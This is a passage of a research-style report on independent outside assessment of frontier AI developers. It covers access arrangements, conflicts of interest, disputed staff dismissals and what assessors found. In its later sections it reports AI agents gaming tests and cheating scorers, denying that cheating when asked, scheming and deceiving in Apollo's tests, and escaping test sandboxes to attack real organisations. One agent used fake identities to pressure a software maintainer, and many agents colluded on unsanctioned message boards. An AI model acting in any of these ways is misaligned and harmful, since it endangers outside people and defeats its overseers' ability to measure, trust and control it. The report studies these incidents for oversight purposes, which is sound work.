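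METR's team at Anthropic, which gained its employee-like access in October, had six members. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, as objecting that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell welcomes the access but expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His objection is convincing if the aim is to audit the entire company. Six people could still do useful work on a narrower question, provided they make clear in their report what they didn't examine.

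OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes four pilots. OpenAI says the assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Each assessor gets a different selection.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
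| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and selects the staff whom Apollo can interview |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
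| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, raw reasoning, transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing model internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Neither side has defined "deep", Mother Jones complains |

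Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx points out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. And if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule could easily deter employees from raising concerns, especially since OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October over their handling of company information.

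Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, told NPR that the assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. This is a reasonable defence of each pilot taken separately, since a researcher with a precise question may learn more from ten well-chosen checkpoints than from access to everything. But someone has to decide in advance what is relevant, and OpenAI has the final say. Unlike an outside assessor, an employee can follow up an unexpected clue without asking permission.

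thezvi notes that none of the four pilots examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An AAL-2 audit would cover that, so even Apollo's four months inside the company wouldn't qualify as one.

According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement covers less than METR proposed.

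Readers will at least see some of these limits, because Transluce plans to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain such limits, and describes that right as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

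By the start of December 2026, Anthropic had promised the deeper access and begun to provide it. OpenAI had signed agreements for narrower work, and Transluce's part was just starting. This was still a considerable change from March 2025, when Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible".

### Leaks and security

Deeper access gives outsiders more to leak or misuse. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone with grey-box access could analyse a model's word probabilities to work out its size and design. Access to the full internals might help an attacker reconstruct parts of the model. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to prepare a cyberattack, and an honest one who works with several developers might accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

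Developers can reduce these risks with measures that other industries already use:

- keep the weights on the developer's own servers and let assessors work through a controlled interface
- give each assessor only the material needed for the task, through an account that expires automatically
- record which files assessors open and what they do with them
- put the most sensitive work on monitored company devices or in a supervised room
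- screen assessors beforehand and bind them to confidentiality agreements

Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of computer hardware, might eventually protect both assessors and developers. An assessor can run a private test on a private model inside one without either party seeing the other's material, so the developer can't train its next model on the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have taken part in trials of the technique, but only with small systems that no customer uses. All parties also have to be online at the same time, which makes the method awkward to use.

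None of these measures removes the risk completely, but developers have a security problem even without assessors. Brundage and colleagues say that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Leading developers employ thousands of people, so half a dozen screened outsiders on monitored laptops would probably add little to the risk of losing ordinary secrets. The weights need stricter protection, since one copy would be enough to run the model without safeguards. Assessors can do most white-box work on the developer's machines, so they rarely need a copy.

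Published findings can also help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, as long as it has a time limit. But a finding that managers ignored their own release policy wouldn't help an attacker, so this reason for delay wouldn't apply.

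### Staff time and delay

For every outside assessment, the company's employees have to prepare documents, set up accounts and answer questions. Often these employees would otherwise be working on safety. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each assessment and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate everything from scratch. Repeat assessments should also take less staff time, because the developer can reuse the secure setup and much of the documentation.

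Delay is a more serious objection for a company in a race. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, roughly a quarter of the 110 days between major frontier models that Gomez and colleagues cite. But the launch slips by that much only if the assessors start after everything else is finished. If they work alongside the developer's testers during the last month of development, the delay might be a few days. It would be longer if they found something serious, but then it would be worthwhile.

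### When the test itself does harm

A test of hacking ability can harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests meant to be sealed off, and then got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the cases dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. They happened because the tests were misconfigured. METR was investigating the incidents by October, according to Tom's Guide.

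Anthropic responded by halting external cyber evaluations, which it announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The halt made sense as an emergency measure, because a model that is good at hacking shouldn't run in an environment that nobody has checked. But during the halt, Anthropic gave up a source of independent evidence about the hacking ability that had just caused harm.

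Testing by developers themselves can be dangerous too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and any developer that wants to know how well its model can hack has to let it try somewhere. The danger comes from putting a capable model in a badly sealed environment, whoever runs the test. In outside testing, though, the developer and the assessor may each assume the other has checked the environment. A contract could make one of them responsible for confirming that the test is isolated before it starts, and name someone at each organisation with the authority to stop it.

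## What makes an assessor independent?

An assessor who has seen everything at a developer may still avoid an awkward subject or soften its report if the developer has some hold over it. A reader can check for such a hold by asking six questions:

- Who chose the assessor?
- Who pays it?
- Who set its questions?
- Who decides what it may publish?
- What other business, shareholdings or personal ties connect it to the developer?
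- Can the developer's staff speak to it freely?

### How each one can bend a result

The choice of assessor can change the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose Heron is unsafe and five competent assessors each have a 30 per cent chance of missing this. If somebody picks one at random, Heron passes 30 per cent of the time. If the developer can sound out all five and hire the one that seems most favourable, Heron passes whenever at least one of them would have missed the problem. If their errors are independent, that happens 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Real developers can't shop around this freely, because there are few assessors and little time before a launch, but they do learn which assessors are strict.

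A developer can also influence who does the work at the assessor it has chosen. Transluce agreed to let OpenAI screen Transluce's embedded staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are sensible reasons to refuse someone, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company that cited security was really avoiding a harsh critic.

Payment matters most in borderline cases. An assessor that needs another contract from Heron's developer can favour the developer without writing anything false, by scoring a half-useful answer as unhelpful or by stopping its search once it has done what the contract requires. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the test is whether an auditor will lose its business after an unfavourable report. By that test, an assessor that charges nothing can still be dependent, because the developer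 can refuse it further access.

Whoever chooses an assessor's questions can get an answer that is true but misleading. An assessor asked only whether Heron helps novices may correctly report that it doesn't, and never find out how much it helps trained virologists. Constantin reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to work to. METR's November agreement gives it more freedom. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted by thezvi, METR sets its own priorities, but only for the single training run that the agreement covers. The scope of an assessment can also change after work begins. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed their pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

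A developer that can suppress unfavourable reports can distort the public record even when every published report is accurate. METR and Redwood Research accepted unusually strict terms when they each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it had cut. They said they expected more transparency in future.

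Transluce's later terms are better. Transluce may say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. This lets it bypass a manager who dislikes a finding, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

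Other ties are harder to see from a contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that an assessor may employ people who used to work at an AI company and still hold shares they can't yet sell. Assessors may also hope for a job at the company they are examining. In an unusual case, thezvi relays a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain a separate company, but a potential buyer has a tie to the assessor that readers should know about.

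Personal ties may be impossible to avoid. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close relationships with such staff, NPR reports. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Banning all such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work, so it makes more sense to disclose them and keep people with the closest ties off the relevant project. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

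Finally, an assessor's independence depends on whether staff can speak freely. Heron's records might show that a manager approved the release after reading the test results. An engineer could add that the manager had ten minutes to read them. If the engineer fears for her job, the assessor will probably learn only what is in the records.

### Evidence from other kinds of audit

The usual cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. But we can't tell from one case how much the fees mattered, because other firms with the same conflict of interest may have audited honestly.

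An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence. Polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid, to measure the plants' emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement on 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

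About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne matter), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

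Better audits changed what the regulator knew, and they also led the plants to pollute less. Emissions fell by about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much emissions vary between plants), mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

There are several reasons to be careful about applying this to frontier AI:

- The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks.
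- An instrument can measure particulates, and the law set a limit. Nobody has an instrument for "substantial assistance" with a weapon, so a second assessor who re-checks a judgement about Heron may simply disagree with it.
- The regulator had legal power over the plants, while most AI assessors report to nobody who could stop a release.
- Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors. An expert on hacking can't replace a virologist.

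The size of the effect may not carry over either. Gujarat's auditors were falsifying readings on a large scale, and there is no comparable evidence against today's AI assessors. METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's reasoning several times. The most transferable lesson is probably that auditors respond to incentives, so assessors who now behave well might behave differently if they came to depend on developers' contracts. Re-checks look easy to copy too, at least for test scores. A second assessor could repeat a random tenth of the first one's tests on Heron, without the developer or the first assessor knowing in advance which tests would be repeated.

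### Who pays assessors now

Assessors at frontier developers have quite different sources of money, but every one of them still depends on a developer for something.

| Assessor | Who pays | What still ties it to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Mainly donors; it accepts no compensation for its evaluations | Developers provide access and free computing; some personal ties |
| Transluce, in its OpenAI pilot | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI decides on further access |
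| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Accenture's other business with Anthropic |
| AISI | The British government | Developers give access voluntarily |

METR has the money to be fairly independent. It takes no payment for its evaluations, as its *Featured Research* confirms, and CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million, raised in six months. Its contributions in all of 2024 were $13.6 million. The money makes it easier for METR to turn down bad terms, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR accepted a heavily restricted summary in the summer pilot, which fits his description, although it may also have judged limited work better than none.

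Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work. It cited the urgency of the work as justification, admitted that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. For now, the arrangement has the same basic conflict of interest as Andersen's, because the client pays for the examination and does other business with the examiner's firm.

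A commercial tester with several clients depends less on any one of them. Irregular, a security firm, has tested models for Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. But Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from all three got out of its tests and compromised outside organisations, and that the developers pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. Irregular replied that the models had not made a sophisticated escape and that no issues remained open. After such an incident, somebody else should investigate, because the tester has its own reputation to protect.

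Outside investment is another way to avoid relying on developers' fees. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how models perform on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. But investors expect a return, so they may eventually push such a company towards the customers with the most to spend.

Government institutes, which many people would trust most as assessors, don't need developers' money, but they still have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Transformer notes that companies have no obligation to act on AISI's findings, and that AISI can't test a model before release unless the developer cooperates. An institute that expects to ask for access to a developer's next model has some reason to avoid a public dispute over the current one. Its government may also want AI companies to invest in the country. These pressures are weaker than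 the threat of losing a contract.

### What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for

Assessors have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on common terms. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, covers independence, access and transparency, and METR staff helped write it, according to METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025). An assessor that adopts it answers a list of questions about its working conditions and conflicts of interest. Because of this standard, readers know SecureBio had only four days with OpenAI's Astra model.

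AEF-1 revealed that shortage of time but couldn't prevent it. Disclosure helps readers discount a weak assessment and may embarrass a developer into offering better terms next time, but a developer that doesn't mind the embarrassment can offer the same terms again.

In its open letter of September 2026, the forum went further and asked for full editorial control. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which then accepted a pilot in which OpenAI's restrictions limit Transluce's editorial control. If even an organisation so close to the letter settled for less, smaller assessors will probably struggle to negotiate full control. Transluce will at least document its conditions under AEF-1.

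### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers showed how difficult it can be for staff to work with outsiders. OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

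The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dispute to a suspected leak. On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then Redwood's chief scientist, and METR had contracted him to help with the Hugging Face investigation. He denies giving confidential information to reporters.

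The three researchers describe their dismissals differently:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he objected that "talking to METR was my job."
- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He had shared a safety proposal with Greenblatt, but says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he first removed company secrets.
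- Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and believe the stated reasons were pretexts. Korbak thinks the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

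OpenAI rejects this. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what they had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company as saying that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling was not limited to work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

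Outsiders can't settle which account is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private and has not published its evidence, while the researchers have an interest in clearing their names. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to protect the designs of its models. Anthropic, which offered METR much broader access that month, also told its employees not to share model architectures, but it told them to share other information, with listed exceptions. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for similar clarity "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are," in a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

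The dismissals could weaken outside assessment even if OpenAI had good grounds for every one, because a cautious employee who had watched three colleagues leave for disputed reasons would plausibly say less to an assessor. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and Balesni says that some worry about searches of their personal phones. Both men have a stake in the dispute, and nobody has surveyed the remaining staff.

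OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to embed outside assessors. Its November agreements provide some of the missing rules, such as a list of employees Apollo may interview. The three researchers see those rules as a retreat. In a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retract. thezvi reports that all three think the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. With an approved list, employees know whom they may talk to, but the list protects only the people OpenAI has already chosen.

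### Four possible remedies

No single remedy deals with all six parts of independence. The table assumes that each one works as its supporters intend.

| | Pooled fund | Accreditation | Assignment by a regulator | Legal protection for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Fixes it | Only excludes the unqualified | Fixes it | Lets outsiders choose themselves |
| Payment | Mostly fixes it | No | Only with public money or a levy | No |
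| Questions | In part | In part, through required methods | Yes, if the regulator sets the scope | Only for outsiders' own research |
| Publication | No | In part, through reporting rules | Only if the law requires it | Only for outsiders' own research |
| Other ties | In part, through rotation | Yes, if someone enforces the rules | In part | No |
| Staff who speak | No | No | Only with added protection | Yes, if it covers employees |

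Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay assessors. Each leading developer would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a share of 0.05 per cent, for example, would come to about $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would limit how long an assessor could work with one company, so that the two did not become too close. This would copy two of the Gujarat reforms, because the company being assessed would no longer choose its assessor or pay it directly.

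The fund would leave the developer in control of access and publication. If contributions were voluntary, an angry company could stop paying, and the others might hesitate to cover its share. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start the fund, and want industry to help set the criteria for assessors. Industry money doesn't have to ruin such a body, and they point to Germany's TÜV inspection organisations, which began as an association that more than twenty entrepreneurs founded to inspect boilers after an explosion in 1865. But a boiler owner stood to lose the boiler and possibly his life, while most of the harm from Heron would fall on other people.

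Accreditation means that a recognised body checks assessors' competence and impartiality, as already happens under inspection standards in other industries. It would help a hospital distinguish a serious assessor of Heron from a firm that sells certificates. Fathom wants governments to license what it calls independent verification organisations. Its head, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, assessors could come to depend on developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence can discourage this if the government is willing to revoke it. But Arthur Andersen's auditors were licensed too, and accreditation alone would still let Heron's developer choose the most lenient of the accredited assessors.

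Having a regulator assign assessors solves that problem directly and comes closest to what the researchers did in Gujarat. The regulator could match assessors to models by expertise, then choose at random among those who qualify. Governments have been slow to take this step. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require large developers to commission independent audits starting in 2028, which leaves the hiring to the companies. Assignment also depends on a regulator that understands the field and resists political pressure. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, and fewer have the right specialists, so the regulator might sometimes have only one candidate.

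Legal protection would help researchers whom nobody has appointed. A company's terms of service may forbid the prompts that a safety researcher needs to send, so she risks losing her account or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers commit not to punish research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly. A law would be more reliable, because a company can withdraw its commitment. Such protection needs no fund or list of approved assessors, and it allows people to do research that a developer would never commission. But it gives them no more access than customers have, and someone would need to decide what counts as good faith, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher.

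Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. A law could extend these protections to employees who answer an assessor's questions. The OpenAI dispute suggests that such a law would be hard to apply, because the company maintains that it punished only the mishandling of secrets. The law would do little to protect employees unless an outside body could examine the evidence for such claims.

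## What have outside assessments found, and what could they not show?

Outside assessors have had few of these protections, but several have still contradicted a developer or found something it had missed. This may be because they were freer to report bad news, used a test the developer hadn't thought of, or put in more hours. A developer could get new tests and more hours by hiring staff, so only the freedom to report bad news is an argument for independence itself.

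### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version for scheming. Apollo gave the model a goal and put it in situations where deceiving people would help it reach that goal. According to Anthropic's system card, the early version deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo thought the model's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed in practice, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version to customers or inside the company.

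Anthropic had seen something similar in its own tests. It attributed most of the problem to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and trained later versions to resist such instructions. It did not repeat Apollo's tests on the final version, and based its view that the released model no longer behaved this way on its own monitoring.

This finding probably came mostly from Apollo's specialised tests rather than its independence, since Anthropic's staff had already noticed the underlying weakness. Apollo's independence is more evident in its advice not to deploy the new model, which an employee would find harder to give. But Apollo's published opinion was about a version that was never sold, and the public had only Anthropic's opinion of the released version.

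### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR's usual measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without its usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire.

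METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
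| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The scoring rule can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a set of long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success, so the rule determines whether tasks of this length are considered within the model's reach. Dropping the four attempts gives 50 per cent, but this can also bias the result, because the model may have cheated on the tasks it couldn't solve.

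METR also had few long tasks to work with. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so discarding a handful of attempts can remove most of the useful evidence.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, in agreement with OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement (Critical). It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had provided.

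OpenAI's staff could have found the cheating by reading the same transcripts, and they had told METR about related incidents inside the company. METR's main contribution was to publish all three numbers. Its standard method would have produced a single figure, which most readers would have had no reason to doubt. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes that figure as roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6.

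In July, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that AISI had found the same problem, with every model it tested trying to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit to cheating.

### AISI's test on the live internet

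A week after publishing those rates, AISI discovered that one of its tests had gone badly wrong. The test compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks for models to attack, using seven models and a total of 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models access to the real internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

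Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's two came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is about 21 per cent of its 43 runs, compared with 3 per cent of Sol's 35. These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would do this again, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

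AISI found nothing of this kind in the remaining 44 runs, which were shared among the other five models. With an average of about nine runs each, that doesn't show much about any one model. A model that misbehaves in a fifth of runs would still have about a 13 per cent chance of not misbehaving in any of nine (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13).

AISI's design contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but gave no explicit rules for using the internet. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour.

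AISI found this without looking for it, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour. The discovery came from the test's permissive conditions and from ordinary security monitoring, which a developer could have too.

AISI was also investigating its own mistake, which gave it the conflict of interest that outside assessment is supposed to avoid. It said it planned to have METR review the incident. It tightened its controls on internet access, began adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and started checking old tests for similar behaviour. In October, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

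### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI then looked for this behaviour in a simulation, where no real system was at risk. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the cyber classifiers off, and counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the exercise. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local systems.

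OpenAI's own tests had ranked the models in the opposite order. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes a starker comparison from OpenAI's launch announcement, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

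Both sets of results can be right. Routine coding gives a model much less reason to attack anyone than a hacking exercise does. AISI's headline figure also counts completed attacks, so if two models try equally often, the better hacker scores worse. Astra is a far better hacker than Sol, which probably accounts for some of the gap. It may not account for all of it, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often.

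The 29.2 per cent is harder to interpret because Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. But people often leave agents to work unattended, so the test isn't unrealistic on that point.

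OpenAI could have built the same simulation, so AISI's result came from its choice of method. Independence mattered less for that result than for what the public heard. OpenAI's system card described outside findings of simulated supply-chain attacks, but Socket complains that the launch announcement left them out. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

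### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

Developers have investigated some incidents alongside outsiders. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On the same day, three outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), in which they tried to work out what the agents had been doing and why.

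SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* summarises the conclusions about the motive for the attack. The agents had been sharing messages on an unauthorised board, many of them about how to pass "impossible" test challenges by tricking the automatic scorer. The attack grew out of that work, and its main purpose seemed to be to find out how the scorer operated. It is alarming that hundreds of agents cooperated in a real crime, but reassuring that they apparently did so only to get a better score.

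Redwood Research says that OpenAI disclosed two further facts in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference: agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Both were outside the agreed scope of the external assessment, which covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. Nearly all the data that the outside assessors analysed came from 7 to 13 July. The public has only OpenAI's word on how the problem began and whether the company should have caught it earlier.

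OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of computing credits for the work but didn't pay the researchers, who stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those they marked. Their report was valuable because they interpreted the agents' motives with no stake in how reckless OpenAI's models looked. OpenAI's employees couldn't have done that however long they worked, whereas the researchers had only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI says in its Astra system card that it put strict controls on training and evaluation after the incident.

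### A fourth incident at Anthropic

Preparing for an outside assessment can lead a developer to find problems it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic realised that its search had missed a batch containing a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

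METR hadn't examined anything yet. Anthropic might have found the missing batch anyway, but having to hand over complete records seems to have been a better check than its first search.

Anthropic's staff also corrected their own interpretation. In July they had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. They later reran the models from points in the transcripts, editing the evidence to see whether the models would act differently. Mythos 5 mostly continued when the signs that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The change in interpretation came from better methods and more time inside the company. METR's investigation, initially for eight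 weeks, will show whether outsiders interpret the evidence the same way.

### When outsiders agree

Outside assessors have also confirmed developers' conclusions. METR, for example, agreed that the sabotage risk from earlier Claude models was very low. It also judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and found no changes to the model's design or training incentives that would alter the risk.

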